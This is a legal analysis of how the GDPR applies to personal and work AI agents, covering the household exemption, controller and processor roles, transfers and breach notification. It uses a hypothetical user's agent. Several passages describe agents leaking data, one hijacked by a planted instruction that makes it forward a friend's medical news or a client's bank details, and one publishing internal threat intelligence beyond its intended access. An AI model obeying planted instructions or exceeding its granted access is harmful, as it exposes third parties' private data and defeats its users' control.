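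In the Finnish case the CJEU asked instead whether the activity's "purpose is to make the data collected accessible to an unrestricted number of people". Anna's purpose was to manage her mail. The wording of Article 2(2)(c) also gives her some support, because it exempts processing "in the course of" a household activity, and one can read this to include things that go wrong during the activity. In all four decided cases, people lost the exemption because of something they did deliberately: Lindqvist and Buivids published, Ryneš chose where the camera pointed, and the preachers went to strangers' doors.

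It would arguably also be unfair if an accident could end the exemption. Many of a controller's duties, such as choosing a legal basis and securing the data, apply before anything goes wrong. Anna would learn only afterwards that she should have met duties that had not seemed to apply to her.

However, the purpose formula is weaker than it looks. The Finnish judgment offers it as one of two alternatives, and the other, that the activity extends even partially to a public space, does not mention purpose. When the court turned to the preachers' lists, it asked only whether the preachers had made data accessible to a potentially unlimited number of people. The Buivids judgment, seven months later, cites the Finnish judgment but again looks at the activity's effect rather than its purpose. But Buivids meant to publish, so the court had no reason to choose between purpose and effect.

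SCL's *Buivids*, a commentary published by a British society for technology lawyers, criticizes this whole line of cases. It argues that the court confused the subject of the processing with its purpose in Ryneš's case, and that it seems to have focused on the lack of access controls in Buivids's case. If the court did focus on that, current law is bad for Anna. An agent that posts something on a public page because nobody restricted what it could do presents much the same problem.

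Much may depend on what Anna had allowed the agent to do. If she had given it an account on a public site, such as Moltbook, and told it to post there, publishing was part of the activity and only the choice of content was a mistake. A regulator would then have a strong case that the exemption does not cover the post. Her argument from purpose is much better if she had never connected the agent to any public site and it gained access to one on its own. In both situations, her argument would weaken if she learned of the post and left it online, because she would then be choosing to keep it available.

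Even if the household exemption ends, it probably ends only for the post. The GDPR applies to individual operations, so the agent's ordinary sorting of mail could remain a household matter while Anna is responsible for publishing the post. She could not claim that the post was journalism, because the CJEU limits journalism to activity whose purpose is to inform the public. She is unlikely to face a large fine. Recital 148 allows a reprimand instead of a fine when the infringement is minor or the fine would be a disproportionate burden on a private person. The Swedish court calculated Lindqvist's fine by multiplying SEK 100, an amount based on her means, by 40 for the severity of the offence.

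The hijacked agent described earlier is a different case, because it forwarded the friend's medical news to one stranger's address. One recipient is not an indefinite public, even if the recipient is a criminal. If the attacker then publishes the news, the attacker has made it public. So the exemption probably still applies to this leak, the worst thing that happened to the friend, but a careless public post of something trivial might end it. This odd result follows because the tests depend on how many people could see the data, regardless of how much harm they could do.

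### Profiles of friends and acquaintances

An agent with a memory will build profiles of Anna's contacts whether or not she asks. It may record that one friend is recovering from an operation, that another has money trouble, and that a third stops answering when politics comes up. An address book with birthdays and children's names is a simple version of this, and it is exempt.

It is more doubtful whether the household exemption covers a fuller profile. The CJEU extended it to correspondence and address books that concern other people's lives "incidentally", but a friend's private life is the main subject of a file meant to describe the friend's health, finances and opinions. The Finnish court that referred the Jehovah's Witnesses' case similarly considered the preachers' notes more than an informal address book, since they were about strangers and recorded religious beliefs. However, the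 CJEU based its answer on the preaching and on the lists the preachers passed on, not on the sensitivity of the notes. Anna's profiles stay with her, apart from the copies that go to the model provider, and people have always been free to keep diaries about their friends.

Where the agent gets its information may matter more. If it works only from messages that people sent to Anna, the case for the exemption is fairly strong. If it also searches the web for everyone who writes to her and saves what it finds, it begins to resemble Ryneš's camera, which collected data about people who had no dealings with him. It is an open question whether the web counts as a "public space" in the sense used in that case. Reading a friend's public page surely can't be enough on its own to lose the exemption, but systematically collecting data about near-strangers would be much harder to defend as purely personal.

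The answer is clearer when Anna uses the profiles outside her private life. If she lets out a flat as a business and has the agent rank applicants, or searches friends' messages for potential customers, the exemption does not cover that use, because recital 18 excludes activities with a commercial connection. This is true even though the data came from a private mailbox and never left the laptop.

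### The Spanish regulator's advice to users

The AEPD wrote its February guide to agents for organisations and left out domestic use, though it noted that such use may also have compliance implications. In October it published ten recommendations for private users, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*. Europa Press reported on them on October 27 in *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

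The AEPD suggests that users ask five questions before they delegate anything: what the agent can see, what it can remember, what it can do in their name, where it sends their data, and whether it affects anyone else. It advises them to connect one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and to let the agent read data but change or delete it only with their agreement. It also recommends choosing assistants that process data on the user's own device where possible, and checking whether the provider uses their data to develop models, because removing it afterwards may be difficult.

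The recommendation on other people's data closely matches Anna's situation. A user's mail, calendar, photos and chats contain information about relatives, friends, colleagues, clients or patients who never decided to deal with the AI. The AEPD warns that the user's permission does not entitle the user to do whatever they like with these people's information. Users should consider whose data a source contains before connecting it. They should not use an agent to collect or infer sensitive details about others, such as their health, beliefs or finances, or to make decisions that affect them, without first considering whether this is appropriate and lawful. If the agent writes to people, they should be able to tell whether they are dealing with the user or the assistant.

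The AEPD's *Cuidado con lo que le confías* tells chatbot users to remove details that identify other people from what they type. They can do this because they decide what to paste. The advice is harder to follow with an agent, because nobody can take the names out of a whole mailbox before the agent reads it. The user therefore has to protect other people's data mainly by choosing which sources to connect.

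The AEPD reminds users that they may be responsible for actions they permit their agent to take. It recommends that they turn on confirmation before the agent sends, publishes, shares, deletes, pays or accepts terms, and that they avoid "always allow" settings unless they really need them and understand their scope. It also warns against tasks that combine content from strangers, access to private information, and the power to act in the user's name. As an example, it advises against telling an agent to summarise new emails and reply to them all. This is roughly what people install a personal agent to do. Users who still want it should require confirmation before any outgoing action. Limits written into the instructions are not a substitute, because the agent may not follow them.

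None of this settles whether the GDPR applies to Anna. The warning about responsibility does not refer to a particular law, and a person exempt from data protection law can still be responsible under a contract or civil law. For an exempt user, the recommendations are good practice, but they could matter in a dispute, because a friend's lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful person would have done.

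### What a harmed friend can do

If the exemption covers Anna, the friend has no rights against her under the GDPR. The friend can't demand a copy of the agent's notes, require her to erase them or claim compensation under Article 82. A complaint to the regulator may still be worthwhile, because the regulator first has to decide whether the exemption applies. The case against Ryneš began with a question from one of the people he had filmed. The friend can also use GDPR rights against a company that handled the message, such as the model provider, to the extent that it is a controller. That may not help much if the company did nothing wrong and Anna's settings caused the leak.

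To bring a claim against Anna herself, the friend would have to rely on national civil law, which differs between countries. Such claims do not depend on whether she is a controller. Article 9 of the French Civil Code gives everyone a right to respect for their private life. German courts protect a general right of personality through tort law, and Spain has had a statute on civil claims for invasions of privacy since 1982. In England the friend could sue for misuse of private information or breach of confidence. Depending on the country, a court can award damages or order Anna to delete the information and not repeat it.

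Such claims are weaker when the disclosure was accidental. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the English High Court dismissed claims for misuse of private information and breach of confidence after hackers attacked a retailer. Both claims require the defendant to have done something with the information, and failing to keep hackers out was not enough. If a stranger hijacks Anna's agent, she will argue that she too only failed to keep an attacker out. The friend can reply that Anna's case is different because her own software sent the email, using permissions she had given it. An accidental public post is easier for the friend because there is no attacker to blame. A negligence claim is also difficult in England, because distress alone does not usually count as damage.

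The friend also has to find out what happened. An exempt user has no GDPR duty to tell anyone about a leak, and the friend has no GDPR right of access to the agent's logs. Unless Anna discloses the leak or the information surfaces somewhere, the friend may never bring a claim. Even with good evidence, a lawsuit over one leaked message could easily cost more than it brings in.

If the exemption does not apply, the friend is in a much stronger position. Article 82 covers distress as well as financial loss. The CJEU decided in 2023 that the claimant must prove some harm, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness (case C-300/21). Private people do bring such cases against each other. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court in Oxford found a man liable to his neighbour for harassment and breaches of UK data protection law over his home security cameras.

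National legislators could close part of the gap. According to the case summary *Criminal proceedings against Lindqvist*, the CJEU accepted in 2003 that a member state could extend its data protection law beyond the directive's scope. Like the directive, the GDPR does not cover household activity, so a country could probably still give people like Anna's friend a right to be told about a leak, as long as the rule did not conflict with other EU law.

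## The same agent used for work

Anna, the hypothetical user, loses the household exemption when she uses the agent for paid work. Someone then has to meet a controller's duties, and who that is depends on her job, even if the software and most of the data are the same. She might be a freelance accountant whose agent reads clients' invoices, bank statements and payslips. Or she might work for an accounting firm and have installed the agent on a company laptop without permission, connected it to her work mailbox, and paid for the language model through her own consumer subscription.

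### Purposes and means

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains the roles of controller and processor in Guidelines 07/2020, finalised in July 2021. A controller must decide both the purposes and the means of processing, which are why and how data is processed. Because any contractor has to make some decisions itself, the EDPB distinguishes essential from non-essential means. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB publishes guidelines on the concepts of controller and processor* gives examples of both. Only the controller may decide the essential means, which include the type of data, the people it concerns, the retention period and the recipients. A processor may choose non-essential means, such as the type of IT system or the details of security measures.

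When Anna uses the agent for her freelance work, she decides that it should read her mail to prepare accounts. She also decides which clients' files it may open and which model provider receives the text. The provider decides which servers to use and how its model runs. On these facts, Anna is the controller and the provider is her processor.

Anna could be a controller when she advises a client on tax and a processor when she runs the same client's payroll. The EDPB gives the example of an accounting firm that audits a company's books. The firm is a controller if it decides for itself what data it needs and how long to keep it, but a processor if the law sets no specific duties for it and the client gives it very detailed instructions. For the payroll work, Article 28(2) requires the client's written authorisation before Anna brings in another processor. If she connects the agent to payroll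 emails without that authorisation, she breaches the GDPR even if nothing leaks.

### Joint control

The CJEU has twice found an organisation jointly responsible with Facebook for data that only Facebook could see. In the first case, Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German education company, ran a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. In 2018 the court held that the company was a joint controller because it had enabled Facebook to collect the data by opening the page and had chosen the criteria for the statistics (case C-210/16). The court added that merely using a social network does not make someone jointly responsible, and that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility.

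Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. The button made each visitor's browser send data to Facebook, even if the visitor never clicked it and had no Facebook account. In 2019 the court held that the shop was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because both companies benefited commercially. It also held that the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards (case C-40/17).

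A model provider that only answers the agent's calls has no purpose of its own for the clients' bank statements, so it is not in Facebook's position in Fashion ID. If it also trains its models on the statements, that judgment becomes relevant, because Anna gets a service, perhaps at a lower price, and the provider gets training data. A regulator could hold Anna and the provider jointly responsible for the transmission and the provider alone responsible for the training.

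Anna could reply that she has no interest in the training, whereas the clothes shop embedded the button for the publicity Facebook offered. When one company passes data to another for the second company's own purposes, the EDPB treats this as a disclosure between separate controllers. That seems to describe Anna's case better, but she is still responsible because she decided to send the data. The difference matters more to her clients, because if she were a joint controller, Article 26 would let them exercise their rights against either controller, whatever the two had agreed between themselves.

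### Why the agent cannot be a controller

An agent told to "sort out the March invoices" chooses which files to open and which websites to consult. Those choices look like decisions about essential means, which raises the question of whether the agent is itself the controller.

An agent can't be a controller, because Article 4(7) of the GDPR limits that role to a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". Software is none of these, and "agency" here means an organisation. The definition of a processor uses the same list. It would also be impractical to treat an agent as a controller, because a regulator must be able to give a controller orders and fine it, and a court must be able to make it pay compensation, but an agent owns nothing and cannot appear in court. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January report on agents, also states that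 agents are not legal entities and should not become so, even if organisations try to blame them for errors.

The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control what an agent does. But they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. If Anna lets the agent choose among all her files, she has already decided that it may use all of them, and its choice of a particular file counts as part of her processing.

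### The Spanish regulator's analysis of outside services

Besides domestic use, the AEPD's February guide leaves out the development of language models and agents that handle no personal data, and it does not assess whether any particular use is lawful. Its analysis of roles starts from the comparison with a human assistant or travel agency, then considers each outside service separately:

- A service that supplies impersonal facts, such as opening hours or the value of financial assets, has no data protection role if it cannot link the request to a person.
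- A service that translates or reasons about impersonal text has no role either, unless it keeps a history linked to the user. In that case it is a processor.
- If the agent sends personal data to such a service, which may be a language model, the service is a processor.
- An organisation that exchanges personal data with the agent for its own purposes is a separate controller. The AEPD's example is a clinic whose agent sends treatment data to an insurer.
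- A company that supplies the whole agent as a service is a processor for the organisation's data.

Anna's agent mostly sends personal data to a language model. The AEPD's answer holds here only if the model's provider follows its customer's instructions. The AEPD acknowledges this, warning that an outside service may use the data for other purposes, such as retraining models. It also warns that an agent might give consent or enter into contracts on someone's behalf. For example, Anna's agent could accept a website's terms while looking up an invoice, starting a relationship that neither she nor her firm has reviewed. The AEPD therefore expects organisations to document where data goes and each recipient's role, and not to let an agent give consent without some control.

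The guide makes an exception for agents that run entirely locally, where the AEPD sees no need to analyse responsibility further. This is reasonable for the organisations it has in mind, because a firm that runs an approved agent on its own machines has usually settled who the controller is, and the software involves no new party.

It is less convincing as a general rule. If Anna were an employee and ran the language model on the company laptop too, no provider would receive anything, but the question of whether she or the firm was responsible for the agent's notes about clients would remain. A freelancer who processes payroll for a client remains a processor even with a fully local agent, and must follow the client's instructions. Being a controller does not depend on where the software runs either. In *Case C-683/21* (2023), the CJEU held that a Lithuanian health body could be a controller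 of data it had never processed itself.

Few agents are fully local. A web search or a skill that reports usage to its author brings in another party. A more cautious version of the AEPD's view would be that a local agent adds no new roles if someone has checked that it is local and that the existing roles are clear.

### The role of each party

The table applies these tests to both versions of Anna.

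| Party | Anna is a freelance accountant | Anna is an employee without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Controller for work in which she decides why and how to use the data. Processor for work done on a client's detailed instructions. | Usually neither, because she acts under the firm's authority and for its purposes. Controller if she uses the data for purposes of her own. |
| Employer | There is none. Her clients are controllers of their own records. | Controller, because the agent does the firm's work with the firm's data. Processor for work done on a client's detailed instructions. |
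| Model provider | Processor if it only follows instructions. Controller for training or other purposes of its own. | Controller for its own purposes under the consumer terms. For answering the agent's calls it acts much like a processor, but without a contract with the firm. |
| Hosting company | Processor if Anna runs the agent on a rented server, because storing data is processing, even if the data is encrypted. | The same, but again without a contract with the firm. No role if the agent runs on the laptop. |
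| Skill author | No role if the author receives no data. Processor if the author handles data only on Anna's instructions. Controller if the author uses it for other purposes. | The same, except that any instructions would have to come from the firm, which does not know about the skill. |
| Outside site | No role for a site that supplies exchange rates and cannot identify anyone. Processor for a translation service. Controller for a bank or tax office. | The same. |

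Anna's classification as an employee is the least certain entry. The best argument for calling her a controller is that she alone decided to send client data to a new recipient, and choosing recipients is a decision about essential means. But a controller must also decide the purposes, and Anna was doing the firm's work. The EDPB treats employees who process data within their employer's organisation as part of the controller, and regards an employee as a separate controller only where the employee pursues purposes distinct from the employer's. Anna would become a separate controller if, for example, she had the agent compile a list of clients to take to her next job.

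The model provider's role is also disputable. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO suggested that a model's developer and the company that deploys it may often be joint controllers, even if they describe themselves as processor and controller. The developer has already decided much of what happens to the data before any customer uses the model. However, the internal workings of a model resemble the technical choices that the EDPB leaves to processors. A provider that doesn't keep the data or train on it has a good case for being a processor, but each use it makes of the data for its own purposes weakens that case.

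### What the British regulator has said so far

According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the ICO's report on agents, published on January 8, 2026, treats the division of roles as one of the new risks, because an agent may depend on several suppliers. The ICO says users can't always be left to manage these risks alone, since members of the public rarely know how to set up or update an agent's controls. It says suppliers should therefore put good governance in place before they sell an agent and make sure the agent suits the customer's tasks. The ICO also considers it essential to identify at least one controller who can make the controls effective.

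Employed Anna is the closest match to the ICO's remarks on staff who experiment with agents. Such staff may quickly end up processing personal data in ways nobody anticipated. "Shadow" agents, and agents that exist only for a single task, make this processing harder to oversee for the data protection officer, who monitors an organisation's compliance. The ICO thinks clear limits on what staff may do with agents would reduce some of the risks, but it does not explain who is responsible when an employee ignores those limits.

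The ICO describes the report as "early thoughts", and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that it is expressly neither guidance nor a statement of formal regulatory expectations. Firms' duties come from the UK GDPR itself, so they can't rely on the report as a safe harbour, and a regulator can't fine them for departing from it.

Formal guidance on agents had still not appeared by mid-November. The ICO's call for evidence ran from October 8 to November 20. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document on six themes, including accountability, in which the ICO sets out how it currently interprets the law. The document is not binding, but the responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report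 on online advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, has nevertheless said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data intensive technologies* lists roles and responsibilities among the areas where organisations struggle to apply data protection law.

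The EDPB does not appear to have issued guidelines on agents either. Its nearest recent text, the *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, is a July 2026 consultation draft about collecting training data. The EDPB also wants the roles analysed case by case there. For now, organisations in the EU have to work out for themselves how the 2021 guidelines apply to agents, and the Spanish guide is the most detailed help.

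### When an employee installs the agent without permission

If Anna is an employee and her agent leaks a client's bank details, her firm will probably argue that she broke its rules. The CJEU considered a similar defence in *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). In November 2018, a German lawyer who was a client of juris, a legal database company, objected to the use of his data for marketing, except for newsletters. The company still sent him two advertising leaflets in January 2019 and another in May, and he sued for compensation. Part of its defence was that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had not followed instructions.

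The court held that an employee's failure to follow instructions did not by itself free the company from liability. Article 82 of the GDPR presumes that the controller is responsible unless it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The controller must also make sure that its employees follow its instructions. If it could avoid liability by blaming an employee who disobeyed them, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

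A controller can still avoid liability, but only if it proves that there is no causal link between any breach of its own duties and the damage. Those duties include following the Article 5 principles, taking appropriate measures under Article 24 and ensuring security under Article 32.

A ban on AI agents in the staff handbook would therefore not be enough for Anna's firm. The client's lawyer would ask why an employee could install one on a company laptop, why the work mailbox accepted the connection, and why nobody noticed months of traffic to a model provider. The firm would be in a better position if it had blocked unapproved software, restricted access to the mailbox and trained its staff, especially if Anna had deliberately bypassed those controls. Even then, it would have to prove that no failure of its own had contributed.

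The firm might argue instead that Anna did nothing wrong and that the agent ignored her instructions. The judgment does not directly settle this, because the provisions the court relied on concern people acting under a controller's authority, and an agent is not a person. But it would be strange if the firm could excuse itself more easily by blaming software its own employee had set up than by blaming the employee. The AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the user or a human supervisor for failures caused by the design of the processing or the choice of agent.

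The client must also prove damage, and the juris judgment confirms that even a brief loss of control over data can count. A client whose bank details went to a stranger has a much stronger claim than one whose details went only to the model provider. Compensation covers the actual damage and does not rise with the seriousness of the infringement, so the client does not get more money if the agent was unapproved.

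That fact matters more for a fine. In the Lithuanian case, the CJEU held that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf, but not for processing to which the controller cannot reasonably have consented. The firm would argue that it never agreed to the model provider, but its own employee brought the provider in. In Deutsche Wohnen (C-807/21), decided on the same day as the Lithuanian case, the court held that a company answers for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if management did not know about them. The infringement must still be intentional or negligent, and a lack of basic controls on company laptops could well be negligent.

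The juris judgment does not bind British courts, and their own leading case is more favourable to employers. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable for what he did, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. It also held that data protection law does not prevent an employer from being liable for an employee's breaches in other circumstances. Anna was trying to do her job, so her firm would find it much harder to avoid liability for her actions.

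### What a processor contract must contain

A freelancer who uses an outside model needs a contract with its provider. Under Article 28(3), the contract must describe the subject matter, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the type of data, the people it concerns, and the controller's rights and duties. It must also require the processor to:

- act only on the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers outside the EU
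- bind its staff to confidentiality
- keep the data secure
- obtain authorisation for further processors and impose the same duties on them
- help the controller respond to people who exercise their rights
- help with security, breach notifications and risk assessments
- delete or return the data at the end, as the controller chooses
- provide evidence of compliance and allow audits

OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers a standard data processing addendum that covers these points. It treats the customer as the controller and the provider as the processor. In 2025, both companies' business terms ruled out training on customers' data unless the customer agreed. On paper, Anna the freelancer can therefore meet Article 28 fairly easily if she uses a business account.

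The weak point is usually the description of the processing. A standard addendum may describe the data as whatever the customer submits, which in a mailbox could be anything from a parking receipt to a sick note. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission's licence for Microsoft 365 did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and why. The supervisor was applying a separate regulation for those institutions, but that regulation's rules on processor contracts closely match Article 28. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025 after the Commission improved its arrangements.

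Anna has far less bargaining power than the Commission, but the EDPB still holds a small controller responsible if it agrees to a large provider's unlawful terms. Its realistic choice is often to find another provider. Anna can at least write down what her agent will process and exclude the mail it doesn't need. She must also tell her clients about the provider, since the AEPD expects organisations to inform people when an agent brings in new recipients of their data.

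Under their consumer terms, both OpenAI and Anthropic used conversations for training in 2025 unless the user opted out. A provider that does this with client data is using it for its own purposes. Opting out would help, but employed Anna's firm would still have no contract with the provider, which the EDPB regards as an infringement by both controller and processor. The provider could fairly answer that it had no way of knowing that a consumer subscription carried an accounting firm's mail.

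### When a processor becomes a controller

A provider's role can change even under a complete contract. Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaches the GDPR by deciding the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. Bird & Bird's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors* states that a company that uses data for its own purposes is a controller, even if the contract describes it as a processor.

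If the provider promised to process clients' invoices only to answer the agent's calls and then secretly trained a model on them, it would become the controller for that training while remaining a processor for the calls. It would need its own legal basis for the training and would owe the people in the invoices a controller's duties. Anna would not be responsible for the training merely because she had hired the provider, but a regulator could ask how carefully she had chosen it, because Article 28(1) allows her to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

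Retention for security is a harder case. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept prompts sent through its business interface for up to 30 days to detect abuse. This can be seen as part of the secure service Anna ordered, or as the provider protecting itself and the public from misuse. The AEPD lists both security and retraining as purposes a service might have of its own. If the contract discloses the practice, the provider has not broken its instructions, and Article 28(10) doesn't apply. But the provider may still be a controller for the monitoring under the ordinary test, because it decides why and how to do it.

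The same rule can apply to Anna. Suppose a client gives her payroll data with instructions to calculate salaries, and she has the agent search it for people who might want help with their tax returns. She is using the data for a new purpose, so she becomes the controller for the search and will struggle to find a legal basis for it.

### Sending data outside the EU

The GDPR adds further rules for sending personal data to a recipient outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Unless the European Commission has decided that the recipient's country protects data adequately, the parties normally need safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and must check whether local law would undermine them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they do not suit an agent that sends mail all day.

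The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States in 2023. It covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, so Anna has to check whether her provider is on the list. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the decision in September 2025 (case T-553/23), and the claimant appealed. The CJEU struck down both earlier decisions, in 2015 and 2020, so a careful provider also includes the standard clauses in its terms. China has no adequacy decision, so using a cheap Chinese model that runs on servers in China would require much more work. If Anna downloads the same model and runs it on her own computer, using it involves no transfer to China.

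Even if the contract is with an Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary makes a transfer when it passes the data to its American parent. The parent is then a further processor, and Anna must have authorised its involvement. The UK has similar rules, including an extension of the framework for transfers to the United States.

An agent makes these rules harder to follow because it can choose recipients as it works. If Anna asks it to translate a supplier's letter, it might paste the text into a free online service in a country she never considered. The AEPD expects the organisation to record any new destination country and the safeguards for it, which is hard to do if the agent picks the service at the moment of use. If the safeguards are missing, the organisation should consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different type. For Anna, the simplest redesign is to let the agent send client data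 only to services on an approved list.

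## An agent that sends other people's data out

*When your AI agent publishes internal data*, by security and privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, describes a leak that happened without an attacker. Olejnik runs ClawdINT.com, an open site where AI agents research current events and publish scored assessments. About a week after the site opened, someone's OpenClaw agent published an assessment that Olejnik thought was very good. It was well structured and marked its source correctly, but the source was apparently an internal threat intelligence platform at a cybersecurity firm, which the agent could also read. Someone from the platform's vendor asked Olejnik to remove the assessment, and it was taken down immediately.

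In Olejnik's view, the agent "did exactly what it should do" and merely had broader access than intended. An agent connected to several systems combines whatever it finds in them. Unless someone restricts its permissions, it may not distinguish internal material from material it can publish.

Olejnik does not say whether the assessment contained personal data. Threat intelligence often does contain it, for example the aliases of suspected hackers or the email addresses of their victims. Leaking a malware analysis that identifies nobody would expose business secrets, which the GDPR does not cover. If the assessment did identify people, it is less clear whether a leak counts as a breach of security when every part of the system worked as designed.

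### What counts as a breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of it or access to it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) divide breaches into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent can breach confidentiality by forwarding a message to the wrong person, integrity by overwriting a supplier's account number, and availability by emptying a folder.

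In the work version of the invented example, Anna is a freelance accountant whose agent forwarded a client's bank details. The client is a self-employed carpenter, so the details are personal data, which a limited company's bank details normally are not. The leak easily meets the definition of a personal data breach, because an outsider planted an instruction and the agent disclosed the details to someone with no right to them. It does not matter that the attacker needed no password, since the definition does not require a stolen one.

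Now suppose there is no attacker. Anna tells the agent to send the carpenter a summary of unpaid invoices, and it sends the summary to another client with a similar name. She could argue that no security measure failed, because the agent used permissions she had given it. On that view, the mistake may infringe other GDPR rules, but it is not a breach of security.

The argument is weak. The definition expressly includes accidents, and the EDPB notes that security incidents can come from an organisation's own processing as well as from outside attacks. People who misdirect an email also use a valid account, and the EDPB's worked examples treat their mistakes as breaches. The same is true of an employee who was allowed to see the data but copied it for a purpose of his own. The examples differ in who has to be told:

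| What happened | Internal record | Tell the regulator | Tell the people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurance agent received a file that also showed data about two dozen other customers, reported it and deleted it | Yes | No | No |
| A list of 15 course participants, two of them lactose intolerant, went to former participants instead of the hotel | Yes | No | No |
| An insurer put two customers' letters in one envelope, which disclosed a date of birth and a car registration number | Yes | Yes | No |
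| A departing employee copied clients' contact details for a new business | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employment office emailed jobseekers a file with the social security numbers of more than 60,000 of them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A leak of personal data is therefore a breach if the controller did not authorise the disclosure, even if the agent had valid permissions. If the assessment on Olejnik's site contained personal data, publishing it was probably a breach, because the firm had not agreed to make it public.

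### When staff give data to a chatbot

The same test explains how the Dutch regulator treats staff who use chatbots. *Caution* (2024), a press release from the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports several breaches in which employees shared patients' or customers' data with an AI chatbot. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes two of them. An employee of a medical practice entered patients' medical data, contrary to what had been agreed, and a telecoms employee entered a file that included customers' addresses. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog warns firms that use AI chatbots* (2024), the patients' data ended up on the chatbot company's servers, where the company could use it for training.

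The AP counts it as a breach when employees enter personal data on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. If the employer's policy allows entering the data, the AP does not call it a breach, though it may well be unlawful for other reasons.

When Anna is a freelancer, she decides as controller that her agent may send client mail to a model provider. That may be unlawful, for example if she has no contract with the provider, but it is not a breach. When she is an employee who installed the agent without permission, the first client email that reaches the provider is an unauthorised disclosure. On the AP's approach, her firm then has a breach to assess, months before any attack.

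### Telling the regulator

Article 33 requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The Digital Omnibus would relax the deadline and the threshold for notification, but it is still a proposal. The UK GDPR also sets a 72-hour limit.

The EDPB considers a controller aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that only suspects a breach may investigate for a short time before the 72-hour notification period begins. In one of the EDPB's examples, a customer tells a bank that someone else's statement has arrived in the post, and the bank confirms the breach within 24 hours. Delaying the investigation does not postpone the deadline, because a regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify. If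 an outsider supplies clear evidence, such as the misdirected email itself, the controller is aware at once.

An agent's transcript may show a leak hours before anyone reads it. The EDPB's guidelines do not address this case. Their text dates from 2018, apart from one revised paragraph and some editing. An agent cannot be a controller, so an unread transcript probably does not make Anna aware of the breach. But controllers must have measures to detect breaches promptly, and she would have to explain why nobody checked the transcript.

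A controller does not have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The EDPB recommends weighing, among other things, how sensitive the data is, how easily someone could identify the people in it, how many people it concerns, how serious and lasting the consequences could be, and who received it. If the controller has good reason to trust the recipient, the risk can be low enough that the controller only has to record the breach internally. If Anna's agent sent the carpenter's details to another accountant who works with her and who promptly deleted them, she might not need to notify anyone. She has no reason to trust a stranger who planted an instruction to obtain them. The EDPB advises controllers to notify if they are in doubt.

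The notification must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken or planned, and give a contact point. Where possible, it must also give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. The controller can supply missing details later. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

Processors have a simpler duty. Under Article 33(2), a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay, without first assessing the risk. The EDPB considers the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has told it. If a break-in at the model provider exposed the text of Anna's calls, the provider would have to tell her and every other affected business customer. It would be much less likely to notice the leak from her own mailbox. It might see the model request an email to a new address, but such emails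 are routine for an accountant.

Article 33(5) requires the controller to document every breach, including those it does not report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the remedial action, and the EDPB recommends adding the reasons for any decision not to notify. A regulator can ask to see the record. If Anna decides that a misdirected summary posed no risk, this record is her main evidence that she assessed the risk properly.

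### Telling the people affected

Article 34 sets a higher threshold for telling the people whose data leaked. The controller must tell them without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. According to the EDPB, the higher threshold keeps people from receiving many unnecessary warnings, and the main purpose of telling them is to explain how they can protect themselves. The message must be in clear and plain language and should not be part of a newsletter or another routine email.

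There are three exceptions. The controller does not have to tell people if encryption or a similar measure made the data unintelligible to the recipient, or if it acted quickly enough that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it must instead use an equally effective method, such as a public notice. Encrypting the laptop does not help Anna with the first exception, because the agent forwarded the bank details in readable form.

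One of the EDPB's worked examples closely resembles Anna's case. An attacker set up rules in a hypermarket chain's email accounts that forwarded every message containing words such as "invoice" or "payment". The rules ran for three months and exposed data about 99 employees. For 89 of them, the data was only a name and one month's wage. The company told only the other ten, whose salary records had leaked in more detail. The EDPB concluded that the company should have told all 99, because the data could lead to financial loss or identity theft. By the same reasoning, Anna must tell the carpenter.

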